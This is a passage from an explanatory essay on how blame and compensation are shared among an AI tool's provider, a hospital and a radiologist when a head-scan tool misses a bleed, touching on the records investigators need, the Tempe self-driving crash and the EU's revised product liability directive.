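In a hospital, the provider and deployer are usually separate. Suppose the head-scan tool fails to flag a thin bleed and the radiologist misses it too. If the provider knew of this weakness from its tests and left it out of the instructions, the provider deserves most of the blame. If the instructions gave a clear warning but the hospital never passed it on, or allowed her only 20 seconds per scan, the hospital does. If she knew about the weakness, had enough time and didn't check the scan, she is mainly at fault, though a hospital that had seen her skip scans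 before and done nothing would share the blame.

To tell these cases apart, investigators need the provider's test results, the hospital's training and staffing records, and a log of what the tool showed the radiologist and when. Without these records, the supervisor's conduct may be the easiest thing to prove. In Tempe, a camera recorded every time Vasquez looked down, but not the decision to leave her alone in the car.

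Sometimes nobody could reasonably have known about a weakness, so nobody is to blame, but the patient still needs compensation. It makes more sense for the provider or the hospital to pay than for the radiologist to, because they can insure against the loss and spread its cost over many patients. The EU's revised product liability directive moves in this direction by making manufacturers liable, without proof of fault, for harm from defective products, including software. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.
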